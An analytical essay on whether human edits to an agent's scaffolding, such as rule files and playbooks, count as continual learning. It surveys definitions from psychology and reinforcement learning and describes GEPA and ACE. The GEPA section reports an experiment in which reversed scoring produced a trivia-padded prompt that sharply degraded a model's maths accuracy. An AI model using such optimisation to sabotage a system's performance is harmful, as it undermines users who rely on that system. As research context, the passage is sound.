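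*Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, a note in the online collection *Commonplace*, which covers AI systems and knowledge, argues that the important distinction is between temporary and durable changes. It cites another sentence by Simon, who wrote that a system learns when its ability to adapt to its surroundings undergoes a "more or less permanent" change. The note doesn't count a correction in a chat as continual learning, because the improvement ends with the session. If someone saves the correction in a file that later sessions load, the improvement lasts. Simon's sentence doesn't specify where the change must be, so a lasting change to a file qualifies as much as one to the weights.

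*Constraining during deployment is continuous learning*, another of the notes, applies the argument to ordinary engineering. A team might replace a model's unreliable date formatting with a small program, add examples of the house style to the system prompt, or write a script that catches a recurring error. Each improvement persists and adds to the others. The note accepts that some of what weights capture, such as tone and general world knowledge, doesn't reduce to explicit files, and that the steps requiring judgment are still hard to automate.

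Durability is a good reason to consider a saved rule closer to continual learning than a remark in a chat. But the conclusion that the saved rule is learning depends on Simon's definition, which is very permissive. A third note, *Learning is not only about generality*, counts correcting a typo in a collection of notes as learning if a search can then find a note it would have missed. But someone could correct that typo on the day they wrote the note, before the system had any experience to learn from.

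"Permanent" also needs interpretation, and a more sensible reading is that the improvement must not fade on its own. Langley and Simon's 1981 definition, which Barron and colleagues include in their list, required performance to improve "more or less irreversibly". Read strictly, this seems to disqualify AGENTS.md because anyone can delete a line from it, but it would also disqualify trained models because a developer can restore an old copy of the weights.

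Simon's essay is also an awkward source for the notes because it suggests programming as an alternative to learning. According to Scott's reply, *Learning* (1983), Simon argued that people learn slowly and each person has to start again, whereas one program's knowledge can be copied to any number of others. He therefore saw little point in giving computers human-like learning when a programmer could put the knowledge straight in. An engineer who types a rule into a file is doing what Simon suggested, but this also fits his definition of learning.

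### Whether the failures caused the edit

Simon's definition has no condition about experience, but one can be added by asking whether the engineer would have made the edit if the failures had not happened. If not, experience caused the edit. If the engineer would have made it anyway, the edit is redesign, an improvement that did not depend on the system's experience.

In the example, the engineer wrote the rule because the same mistake had appeared in 12 traces. A second engineer might set up an agent for a similar project and copy in a colleague's standard rule file, including the same line about generated files, before the agent has attempted any task. If the two agents are otherwise the same, they will behave identically, but only the first agent's rule resulted from its own experience. The baby's reflex raised the same issue, since its disappearance could be learning or maturation depending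 on the cause.

Nobody can therefore tell from a rule file alone whether learning produced it. The project's history may help, for instance if the engineer recorded which failed task prompted each line. An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could give several engineers the same agent, show only some of them the traces of its failures, and see which ones add the rule.

Several of the edits that LangChain and OpenAI describe pass this test because engineers made them in response to failures they had seen. The developer-written rule files that Gloaguen and colleagues evaluated contained general guidance, so they count as design rather than learning with respect to the evaluation tasks, although some lines may have come from earlier failures.

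Other cases are less clear. If the engineer had planned to add the rule next month and the failures only brought it forward, experience explains when the rule was added but not its content. If the engineer knew about the problem from a previous employer's agent, the rule came from another system's experience. De Houwer and colleagues count two events that occur together once as a regularity, so their definition covers learning from a single trial. A single failure may therefore be enough, since it pairs a hand edit with its loss at the next build.

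A change can depend on experience without being learning. If a server overheats under heavy use and runs more slowly afterwards, the heavy use caused the slowdown, but nobody would say that the server had learned to run slowly.

### The adjusted thermostat

Functional definitions face a similar problem with useful changes. Suppose a homeowner finds the house cold every morning and turns up the thermostat, which then switches on the heating at a temperature where it used to leave it off. The cold mornings were a regularity, and the owner wouldn't have changed the setting without them. If the coding agent learned from its failures, the thermostat seems to have learned from the cold mornings. Scott similarly objected to Simon's definition, arguing that replacing a razor's blade improves the next shave but is not learning.

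A defender of the functional definition can answer that the household learned, and that the thermostat by itself did not. That is reasonable, but if the thermostat counts as part of a learner only together with its owner, the agent may likewise count as part of one only together with its engineer.

Another answer is to add conditions about information and about who makes the change. Davies (2017), in *What is Learning?*, treats learning as a matter of degree, with four marks:

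- The change affects how the system stores or processes information.
- Its purpose is better action in the future.
- It is a response to the system's experience.
- The system makes the change itself.

The line in AGENTS.md clearly has the first mark, since it identifies a folder, forbids an action and gives an alternative, and the model can apply it to tasks that the engineer never thought of. A thermostat's dial stores information too, but only a single number. A sharpened knife lacks the first mark, and so does a memory-foam mattress, which changes shape under a sleeper without storing information for anyone's use. The AGENTS.md edit also has the second and third marks, but it lacks the fourth if the engineer is outside the system.

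Davies argues that downloading skills straight into people's heads, as in the *Matrix* films, would be a poor example of learning because the person doesn't make the change. Skill files that people write for an agent are much the same. Davies also allows that a group of people can be a learner, such as a team of game developers that gets better at using feedback from testers, but notes that the idea of thinking systems spread across several people is controversial.

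Under Scott's own, stricter definition, a system learns when it builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. This rules out the thermostat, which can't interpret its setting as a record of cold mornings. The agent can retrieve and interpret its rule, but the engineer wrote it, and Scott treats facts that a designer supplies as prior knowledge, so the rule would not count as learning. If the agent had written the same line after reading the traces of its own failures, it would count. Who wrote the line therefore matters more under this definition than whether the information is stored in a file or in the weights.

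### Objections to a definition based on weights

Mechanistic definitions, by contrast, can be too narrow. Those from psychology generally require a change inside the organism. An animal's boundaries are usually obvious, but a software agent's are less so. If the agent includes its scaffolding, editing a rule file is a change inside the agent, so even a mechanistic definition might count the edit as learning. The definition excludes the edit only if it treats the model alone as the learner or requires a change in weights. Lövdén and colleagues, who call mechanistic definitions "structural", give one based on changes in a neural network's connection weights as an example that may be too narrow to work across disciplines.

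However, a good reason to treat weights differently is that they determine how the model responds to every context, including one that contains a rule file. A rule is only part of the context, and its effect ends when someone deletes it. On this view, adding a rule gives the agent an instruction rather than a skill.

People also learn from instructions. A person who hears that an electric shock will follow a light may react fearfully to the light without having felt the shock. De Houwer and colleagues count this as learning, but add that it depends on what the person learned earlier about language. A fixed model also relies on earlier training to understand its instructions. But the person remembers the instruction, while the model needs the scaffolding to supply it again in every session. This supports the claim that the model hasn't learned, but leaves open whether the model and scaffolding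 together have, since that system keeps the instruction.

Lövdén and colleagues propose a definition that combines the two approaches. A system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both its range of possible behaviour and its reaction to that information. The phrase "possible behaviour" covers the rats in the maze, which could do something new before they had a reason to. A fixed model doesn't meet this definition, because its own properties stay the same. The model with its scaffolding comes closer, since the edit changes a file that belongs to the system and the agent then handles the same kind of request differently.

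The remaining difficulty is that the system itself has to process the information, whereas in the example the engineer interpreted the traces. When LangChain's AI agents read traces and suggest edits, the software does more of that processing. Lövdén and colleagues also allow for systems within systems, where information from one part serves as the environment of another. The same edit can therefore be learning for the whole system but only new input for the model.

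Barron and colleagues doubt that any single definition of learning will suit every purpose. They propose a broad shared concept, that learning is using information from experience to update a system's properties, and would let each field keep a narrower definition that suits what it measures. Biologists who model the evolution of birdsong can define learning by behaviour, because they only need to know how a young bird's song changes after it hears other birds. Neuroscientists who study the physical basis of learning need a definition that refers to mechanisms.

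An engineer who counts an agent's failed tasks can say that the agent has learned, while a researcher who studies forgetting in neural networks can say that it hasn't. They don't contradict each other as long as each specifies the system and the kind of change. Without these details, a customer who hears that a coding agent "learns continually" can't tell whether its developer retrains the model every week or edits a text file.

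## What definitions of continual learning say about edited scaffolding

AI researchers have proposed several definitions of continual learning, which differ more over whether a system must make its own changes than over whether those changes must be to its weights. An engineer's edit to a rule file therefore counts as continual learning under some definitions that accept learning outside the weights, but not under others.

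### Three assumptions in classical research

According to Hou and colleagues, classical research on continual learning makes three assumptions that its papers seldom state:

- A system gains and keeps its abilities in a training stage before deployment.
- The weights hold those abilities.
- Gradient-based training, which shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, produces the updates, using data that someone collected earlier or supplied from outside.

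The line about generated files in AGENTS.md breaks all three assumptions, because the engineer adds it after deployment, the weights stay the same, and nobody calculates a gradient. By the classical standard, it is not continual learning. But Hou and colleagues regard the assumptions as design choices of the setting in which the field developed. They ask instead when the ability changes (in initial training, later training or use), where the system keeps it (in the weights or the scaffolding), and how the update works (by gradients on ready-made data, by gradients on the model's own output, or without gradients).

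This scheme covers the edited rule file as a change made to the scaffolding during use, without gradients. The survey mentions the rule files of coding tools such as Cline, Aider and Cursor, which developers revise as their projects change. Extra computing on a single question, such as sampling several answers and choosing one, doesn't qualify because it leaves the system unchanged.

Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scaffolding edited by people functionally achieves part of the goal of continual learning, but isn't continual learning "at the mechanistic level". Psychologists' mechanistic definitions require a change inside the learner, but Hou and colleagues use the word differently. They object that a person makes the edits, because they define continual learning as a system acquiring and updating abilities autonomously, through its own interaction with the environment. The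 scheme has no question about who makes the update, so the answers to When, Where and How would be the same if the agent had written the same line after its own failures, even though the verdict could be the opposite.

Their other two reasons are weaker. The first is that systems that do revise their own scaffolding, such as Voyager, which writes and stores skills as code, are still hard to evaluate and reproduce. But the survey accepts that these systems show continual learning "in the genuine sense", so this objection concerns only their maturity. The second is that a rule file written for one project transfers badly to another, whereas abilities in the weights transfer more easily. That makes the rules less useful elsewhere, but knowledge that applies in only one place, such as the layout of a building, is still learned.

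### Agents as functions of their history

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the most precise definition. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and reward. Informally, the paper defines a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning.

At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation. The history, *h*, is the record of all actions and observations so far. An agent is a function, λ, that maps every possible history to probabilities for the next action, λ(*h*). The environment is a similar function that gives the probabilities of the next observation. This definition leaves out how the agent works inside, so Abel and colleagues contrast it with mechanistic accounts of agents. Two devices that give the same probabilities after every history are the same agent, even if one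 stores its past in weights and the other in a text file.

To define "never stop learning", they choose a reference set of agents called a basis. A learning rule, σ, picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates the agent λ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly:

λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

After history *h*, the agent acts as the chosen member σ(*h*) would act. With a neural network, each member of the basis could be the network with one particular setting of its weights, and the learning rule could be gradient descent, the usual training method. The agent stops searching if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member of the basis. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates and that never stops searching under any history possible in its environment.

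Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment using ten mazes with different walls and rewards. At every step there was a one in 1,000 chance that the environment would switch to another maze, without any signal to the agent. The best strategy for one maze became wrong after the switch. They compared two versions of a standard algorithm, one that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate and one whose adjustments shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average.

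### Self-written files and outside edits

The paper doesn't discuss scaffolding, but its definitions can be applied to the coding agent. Suppose the agent maintains its own AGENTS.md. After a failed build it adds a line about generated files, and every later session loads the file. The history has to cover all the sessions since deployment. If *m*(*h*) is the content of the file after history *h*, and *c*(*h*) is the rest of the current context, the agent's behaviour is

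λ(*h*) = F_θ(*m*(*h*), *c*(*h*))

where F_θ is the model with its fixed weights. Writing to the file is one of the agent's actions, so the history determines what the file contains. The function λ is therefore the same before and after the agent adds the line. The growing file is part of how this one agent responds to what has happened to it.

Suppose the basis is all the agents that run forever with one unchanging file. The self-editing agent switches from one of these agents to another whenever it changes its file in a way that affects its behaviour. It is a continual learner relative to this basis as long as it never settles on one version of the file. If it could reach a point where it makes no more useful changes, it isn't a continual learner, even if it has learned a great deal.

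If an engineer instead puts the rule into the system prompt built into the agent's code, the new version is less likely than the old one to edit a generated file by hand, given exactly the same history. A function can't have two values for the same input, so the two versions are different agents, and the engineer has replaced one with the other. Neither needs to have learned anything. In the 2023 paper, the engineer is the "agent designer", who looks for the best agent among those available. That search is separate from the one an agent carries out as it gains experience.

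The result changes if the engineers count as part of the agent. The function λ then describes the whole team, including which edits its engineers would make after each history, so a new system prompt is part of the team's response to the failures. Anything else that prompts an edit must also be included in the team's history. For example, if an engineer adds a rule after reading an article about another company's accident, the article is one of the team's observations.

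The mathematics allows such a wide boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that most agents have several plausible boundaries. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person's stick, which can count as part of the person or as an external object, depending on the activity. They make a similar argument about adaptation. A fixed policy that maps inputs to actions adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. A fixed model that reads a new rule therefore adapts by the first standard but not by the second. The paper leaves open which principles should guide the choice, so it supports drawing the boundary around the engineers but doesn't show that anyone should.

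The result also changes if the edit reaches the agent as an observation. When the scaffolding includes AGENTS.md in the agent's input, a new line from the engineer only makes the agent's history longer. The agent remains the same function, and the engineer is part of its environment. Relative to the basis of agents that each have one unchanging file, this agent switches from one member of the basis to another whenever the engineer changes the instructions, so it could count as a continual learner as long as useful edits keep coming. This makes it easy to qualify, since the agent only has to follow instructions that change.

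The automatic check, which blocks any attempt to save a generated file, could count as a change to the agent or to its environment. If the file-saving tool is part of the agent, installing the check creates a new agent. If the tool is part of the environment, the agent stays the same, and the error message it gets when it attempts the same save is another observation.

The same reasoning applies to weights. When Cursor retrains its Composer model on user interactions and releases the result, the new weights come from outside the deployed model, so the release replaces one agent with another unless the training process counts as part of the agent. In the neural network example, changing the weights counts as the agent's own search because gradient descent is part of the agent. Anyone who uses this definition to deny that edited scaffolding is learning must therefore draw the agent's boundary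 in the same place for retrained models.

### How the basis affects the verdict

The choice of basis can reverse the result even when the boundary stays the same. Suppose the basis consists of the coding agent with every possible setting of its weights, and each version still keeps and reads its own notes. The self-editing agent never changes its weights, so it stays with one member of this basis and is not a continual learner. Relative to the basis of unchanging files, the same agent with the same behaviour can be one. Researchers therefore decide whether changes to weights are special when they choose the basis.

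Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Apart from a special case, every continual learning problem stops being one under some other choice of basis. They argue that any definition involving learning and convergence probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice computing resources and the designer's choices narrow the options. By that reasoning, the natural basis is the possible settings of the weights for a company that trains its own model, and the possible files for a customer who can edit only files. This is sensible, but two companies can then correctly disagree about whether the same agent is doing continual learning.

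The definition of a continual learning agent also doesn't require improvement. An agent that rewrote its rule file at random every night might never settle, so it could qualify. Performance matters only in the definition of a continual problem, which requires the *best* agents to keep searching.

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) note that the field has no agreed definition and suggest a measure that could fill this gap. Researchers usually judge an algorithm by the finished strategy it produces. They argue that this is the wrong goal for continual learning, because a finished strategy would mean the end of learning. For each situation the agent actually reached, their measure compares the reward the agent can expect from that point with the reward it could expect from some fixed alternative strategy, then averages the difference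 over all the situations. An agent adapts well if no fixed alternative has an advantage in the long run.

Applied to a rule file, the measure would test whether any single unchanging version would have done better than the series of versions in the situations that arose. Engineers could estimate this for a few old versions by rerunning past tasks. The result would indicate whether the revisions were worthwhile, regardless of who made them.

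### Learning with limited computation

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) defines continual learning by the agent's objective, which is to earn the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future while staying within a limit on computation at each step. The limit forces the agent to choose what to remember, because with unlimited computing and memory it could keep everything and retrain from scratch after every observation.

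Forgetting therefore isn't always a failure. Losing information that will never be needed again doesn't reduce future reward, and an agent that forgets something useful can still do well if it relearns it quickly. Likewise, if a project stops using its code generator, deleting the rule about generated files from the rule file is good maintenance, even though the agent would score lower on a test of old tasks.

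Another consequence is that a more capable agent may not be a continual learner. In one of the paper's examples, electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. An agent with a large network learns both patterns and then stops changing. An agent whose network can hold only one pattern has to relearn the current pattern each time the season changes, so Kumar and colleagues call the smaller agent the continual learner. Under this approach, "continual learning" describes what a limited agent has to do in a complicated world.

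To apply the objective to scaffolding, it helps to look at what the agent stores. The agent can't reread its whole history at every step, so it keeps a summary called the agent state, *U*. In simplified notation,

*U*(*t* + 1) = ψ(*U*(*t*), *A*(*t*), *O*(*t* + 1))

where *A* is the agent's action, *O* is the observation that follows, and ψ is the agent's update procedure. The state can include weights and stored examples, and there is no obvious reason to exclude a rule file or saved notes. Kumar and colleagues themselves discuss agents that combine a network with an external memory, as many chatbots do, and point out that searching a larger memory takes more computing. A line that the agent writes after a failure is an ordinary update by ψ. A line that an engineer inserts directly is not, unless the engineer is part of the update procedure or the line arrives as an observation. The result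 is the same as under the 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues describe as subjective because it depends on the basis.

How Kumar and colleagues treat retraining makes the wider boundary more plausible. In another version of the electricity example, a new network, trained from scratch on the previous 12 months of data, replaces the old one at the end of every month. They count this as an approach to continual learning, though a wasteful one, because it discards the computation used to train the previous network. No single network learns anything after its release, so the continual learner is the system that includes the replacement schedule. A team that revised AGENTS.md every month from the latest traces would follow a similar schedule, with a person in place of the training program.

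If that person is part of the learner, the limit on resources should presumably cover working hours as well as computing. Kumar and colleagues leave the constraint open because it varies with the technology. For theoretical work, they often replace it with a limit on how much information the agent state can hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) objects that this limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. It proposes making the agent part of the environment's own computation, so that the environment is always bigger than the agent. Capacity would be even harder to measure for a learner made up of a model, its files and several engineers.

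### Definitions for language-model agents

Several 2026 papers include scaffolding in their definitions of continual learning. Kang and colleagues describe continual learning in which the scaffolding evolves while the model stays fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning in language models as increasing competence over time.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a formal definition that covers both kinds of update. An update procedure, U, takes the weights θ, the stored state of the scaffolding *s* and the latest experience *e*. With a fixed model it works as follows:

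U(θ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ) = (θ, *s*ₙ₊₁)

The paper defines continual learning in a language-model agent as using records of the agent's interactions, together with feedback, to update the scaffolding, the weights or both. An update can therefore change the scaffolding and leave the weights as they were. In the paper's definition for classical neural networks, the weights hold what the network has learned, and *s* holds aids to training, such as stored examples. In the definition for agents, the scaffolding can also hold what the agent has learned.

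The definition doesn't specify who carries out the update U. An engineer who reads 12 of the agent's traces and writes a rule based on them has used the agent's experience to update its scaffolding, so the edit appears to count. A rule that the engineer copied in before the agent's first task doesn't appear to count, because the agent had no experience yet for the rule to be based on.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for results. A change in what an agent has stored counts as continual learning only if experience caused the change, the stored material remains usable, later behaviour improves or adapts appropriately, and the agent avoids unnecessary damage to abilities it still needs. By this standard, the engineer's edits would have to help on new tasks as well as the ones that prompted them.

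*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the first post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, sets a much lower threshold. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context, memory, scaffolding or tools. It is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently, and avoids catastrophic forgetting. The post counts CLAUDE.md and skill files as early forms of continual learning, although it describes current models as very weak continual learners.

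According to a footnote elsewhere in the sequence, human edits can count as continual learning, but they are a less effective form because human effort is slow and scarce. An agent that succeeds after several failures and then saves the lesson on its own is a better example. An agent that writes down a user's advice because the user told it to is somewhere in between.

The sequence therefore treats human involvement as a disadvantage, while Hou and colleagues treat it as disqualifying. If engineers could diagnose every failure and fix the scaffolding within minutes, the sequence's objection would almost disappear, but the survey's would be just as strong. The drawback of the low threshold is that it doesn't require experience, so copying a standard rule file into a running agent would make the agent a continual learner before it had learned from anything.

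Chase is equally permissive and says an agent can learn at three layers. In Claude Code, the first is the model, and the second is the program Anthropic supplies around it, which Chase calls the harness. The third is what a user adds, such as CLAUDE.md, skills and a file that lists extra tools. Chase calls this third layer "context", although it consists of stored files and settings. The second and third layers are both scaffolding in the usual broad sense.

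The distinction is useful because it shows how far an edit reaches. A change to the harness affects everyone who uses the agent, while a change to one company's files affects only that company. An agent may save a note while it works, or a separate program may extract lessons from recent traces afterwards. In Chase's account, a user can also start the process by telling the agent to remember something.

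In the post, Chase also recommends LangChain's own products for improving the harness and the context, so the company benefits if customers think of that work as continual learning. The three layers reasonably describe where changes can occur, but he never says what makes a change at any of them learning rather than just an improvement.

Some of these sources don't discuss human edits, so several verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

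| Definition | What must change | Who may change it | Verdict on human-edited scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical research, as described by Hou and colleagues | The weights | A gradient-based training process | Doesn't count |
| Hou and colleagues' own definition | Abilities held in the weights or the scaffolding | The system itself | Serves part of the purpose but doesn't count |
| Abel and colleagues | The agent's choice among the members of a basis, without ever settling | The agent, in response to its history | Can count if the engineers are part of the agent or the edit arrives as an observation |
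| Kumar and colleagues | The agent state, within a limit on computation | The agent's update procedure | Can count if the engineers are part of that procedure or the edit arrives as an observation |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | The weights, the stored state of the scaffolding, or both | Not specified | Counts if the edit draws on the agent's experience |
| *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* | Stored memory, with better later behaviour and no needless loss | The policy that controls the memory | Could count if engineers are part of that policy and tests confirm the benefit |
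| *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* | Any part of the agent, persistently and during deployment | People or the agent | Counts, as a less effective form |
| Chase | The model, the harness or the user's added files | People, other programs or the agent | Appears to count |

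## Who does the learning: the engineers, the model or the whole system

In the generated-files example, an engineer reads 12 failed traces and writes a rule that prevents some of the failures. The engineer now knows something new about the project. The model's weights haven't changed, but the model and its scaffolding together make the mistake less often. A company that calls its product a continual learner usually doesn't specify whether the engineer, the model or the whole system did the learning.

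### Engineers learn and files store the result

In *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1991), Herbert Simon argued that all learning takes place inside individual human heads, so an organisation can learn only when its members learn something or when new members bring knowledge it lacked. On this view, the engineer did the learning in the case of the coding agent, and AGENTS.md is a record of what the engineer learned, like a manual that an experienced employee leaves for a successor. But Simon was writing about organisations of people, and his 1983 definition of learning includes lasting improvements in machines, so it would be a stretch to cite him as denying that the agent learned.

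The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get an AI system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high score doesn't show that the system is good at acquiring skills. In Chollet's view, the intelligence behind a chess program lies in the work of the researchers who wrote it, and the program is the product of that work. Similarly, if programmers know what puzzles an intelligence test contains, they can work out a general solution and put it into code, but then the programmers are the ones who have solved the test.

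Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which requires the situations to be new to the developer as well. Suppose a fresh copy of the coding agent, with the engineer's rule, tool and check in place, passes 39 of the original 40 tasks. The tasks are new to this copy, which has no record of the earlier sessions, but the engineer designed the edits after reading the failures. The score is therefore not evidence of developer-aware generalisation. LangChain's gain on Terminal-Bench has the same weakness.

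Chollet notes that the two measures become identical if the developer counts as part of the system, so this argument can't settle what the system includes. It also applies to training data, which can raise skill as scaffolding does. But it does show that a rising score is poor evidence of who acquired the skill.

### Organisations keep lessons in routines

In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March treat the whole organisation as the learner. They say organisations learn by turning inferences from their history into routines that guide behaviour. These routines include rules, procedures and technologies, and they can outlast the people who devised them. For example, a hospital might adopt a checklist after a surgical accident. A nurse who joins ten years later follows the checklist without having heard of the accident, and the hospital still avoids repeating it.

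The line in AGENTS.md fits this description well. Someone drew an inference from the project's history of 12 failures, and the resulting rule guides every later session, including those started by engineers who never saw the traces. Simon could accept all these facts but would credit the learning to the person who drew the inference, while Levitt and March credit it to the organisation whose behaviour changed.

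The organisational account also applies to many ordinary companies. A carmaker that redesigns its brakes after complaints has learned from experience, but few people would say that the car has. The account therefore supports the claim that a software company and its product together learn continually. It gives much less support to advertising the agent itself as a continual learner, because a customer would reasonably expect such an agent to improve without a team of engineers working on it.

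### What happens when the engineers leave

The engineers and the system can also share credit for an improvement. One way to estimate how much each contributed is to take the engineers away and see whether the system keeps improving.

Suppose the engineer leaves after adding the rule, the tool and the check. The agent still fails only one task in 40, because the edits stay in place. Then the company changes its database, and the agent starts making a new kind of mistake in six tasks out of 40. It keeps making that mistake until somebody writes a rule about it. One would expect this pattern if the engineer did the learning and the files stored the results.

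Suppose the agent can add lessons to AGENTS.md after a failed build. If the number of failures falls from six to two with nobody else editing the scaffolding, at least some of the learning happens inside the system. If an engineer's help would have reduced it to one, the system achieves four-fifths of that improvement on its own.

Whether a system keeps improving without people depends on which people leave. Besides editing the scaffolding, people choose the tasks, write the tests, mark the answers and correct mistakes. A system might keep improving without the people who edit its scaffolding, but stop as soon as nobody marks its answers.

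Failing the removal test doesn't prove that the engineers did the learning, either. Many pupils would stop making progress in mathematics if their teacher left, even though the pupils do the learning. The test measures how much a system depends on people for further improvement, which is usually what a buyer wants to know, but it isn't enough to identify the learner.

### Steps of automation

Software can take over the engineer's work one part at a time. The table shows who does each part as automation increases.

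| Arrangement | Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the edit | Who decides to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person repairs the scaffolding | Person | Person | Person |
| A person tells the agent to note a lesson | Person | Agent | Person |
| The agent proposes an edit for approval | Agent | Agent | Person |
| The agent writes and tests its own edits | Agent | Agent | Automatic test |

When a person tells an agent "you edited a generated file, so write down that you shouldn't", the person has already found the cause, and the agent has little left to do except choose the wording. OpenAI's engineers had likewise found the cause before they asked Codex to build a missing tool. LangChain's agents found the causes themselves, so people only had to review their suggestions. The more suggestions a reviewer rejects, the more they influence what the system becomes, and a reviewer who approves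 every suggestion adds almost nothing.

When an automatic test determines which edits to keep, nobody has to read them. But the test then defines what counts as an improvement, and in most published systems people wrote the test.

### GEPA: revising prompts and keeping the best

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an algorithm that diagnoses failures, rewrites prompts and tests the results without a person in the loop. It works on systems that call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each kind of call. People supply the starting prompts, a set of example tasks, a metric that scores each result from 0 to 1, and a limit on the number of runs. They also supply a feedback function, which returns the score along with any useful text, such as a compiler's error message. The algorithm then follows these steps:

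1. Divide the example tasks into a feedback set for finding faults and a selection set for comparing versions. Score the original system on the selection set.
2. Choose one version of the system from the pool, and one of its prompts to revise.
3. Run that version on a small random batch from the feedback set, and record the traces, scores and feedback.
4. Show a language model the current prompt and these records. Ask it to work out which instructions helped or hurt and to write a better prompt.
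5. Run the revised version on the same batch. If its average score is no higher, discard it. If it is higher, score the new version on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the runs are used up. Return the version with the highest average on the selection set.

Agrawal and colleagues call each revision a mutation, as in evolution. To choose which version to revise, the algorithm first finds the versions with the highest score on each task in the selection set. It drops any version if another scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. It then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. It chooses this way because always revising the version with the best average can trap it in one approach.

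Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. The algorithm drops C because A solves the same task and two more. A leads on three tasks and B on one, so the algorithm revises A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. It keeps B despite its poor average because B may contain an instruction that A lacks. In tests on four benchmarks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the algorithm always revised the best prompt.

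One prompt started as a single line instructing the model to write a search query from a question and a summary of an earlier search. The final version filled most of a page and instructed the model to look for whatever the earlier search had missed. For example, if that search had returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A model, not an engineer, derived this advice from traces, so the edit came from the system's experience in the same sense as the engineer's rule about generated files did.

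People still chose the system's goal, and another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows how much that choice matters. They ran the same loop of diagnosis, revision and testing but reversed the score, so that the algorithm kept prompts that made a model worse at competition mathematics. It found one that padded the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems not used in the search fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model printed the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

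### ACE: small edits to a playbook

GEPA rewrites whole prompts, while ACE adds to a playbook, a list of short written lessons that goes into the model's context. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025) partly because a model that repeatedly rewrites one long text can delete useful details. Each playbook entry has an identifier, a strategy or warning, and counts of how often it has helped or harmed.

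The same model can play all three roles in the update:

- The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
- The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed.
- The Curator turns those lessons into a few new entries.

Ordinary code then merges the new entries into the playbook and updates the counters. In the published design, it also periodically compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only added entries and had no effective way to prune them. In the generated-files example, the Reflector would detect that a build had overwritten the agent's work, and the Curator would add an entry about the schema. The wording of the other entries would not change.

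Unlike GEPA, ACE doesn't rerun tasks to test each edit before keeping it, so it depends heavily on the quality of the feedback. Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence by running ACE with and without the correct answers. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so a stronger model couldn't have been passing on its knowledge.

On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code, the average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2 when it didn't. The answers added little because code that fails usually produces an error message. FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, gives no such signal. Accuracy there rose from a baseline of 70.7 percent to 78.3 with correct answers, but only to 71.1 without them. When ACE updated its playbook during the test, without answers, accuracy fell to 67.3. On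 another financial test, though, most of the gain remained without answers.

The removal test therefore gives different results for the same algorithm. An agent whose mistakes cause visible errors can keep improving after the people who mark its answers leave. But if only a person can tell that an answer is wrong, the agent may fill its playbook with bad advice.

### How much the feedback contributes

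In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and colleagues compare two levels of outside help. An agent handles requests from a simulated bank customer and can search about 700 policy documents. It attempts 97 tasks four times each, and the customer's wording varies between attempts. After each conversation, the agent writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into an external memory, which it can search on later attempts. No person edits the memory.

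In one condition the agent learns only whether it succeeded. In another, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A version without memory provides the baseline. With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, the baseline succeeded in 6.4 percent of conversations, the agent with verdicts in 10.3 percent and the agent with corrections in 17.0 percent. All three did about equally badly on the first attempt, when the memory was empty. By the fourth, the agent with corrections solved 23 tasks and the agent with verdicts solved 14. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved with corrections, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. (The team didn't test it with verdicts alone.)

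For Mistral Large, verdicts alone produced a bit more than a third of the gain that corrections produced. This estimate is rough because the team ran each condition only once. The difference was larger on the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, where corrections led to at least one success on 22 tasks and verdicts on five.

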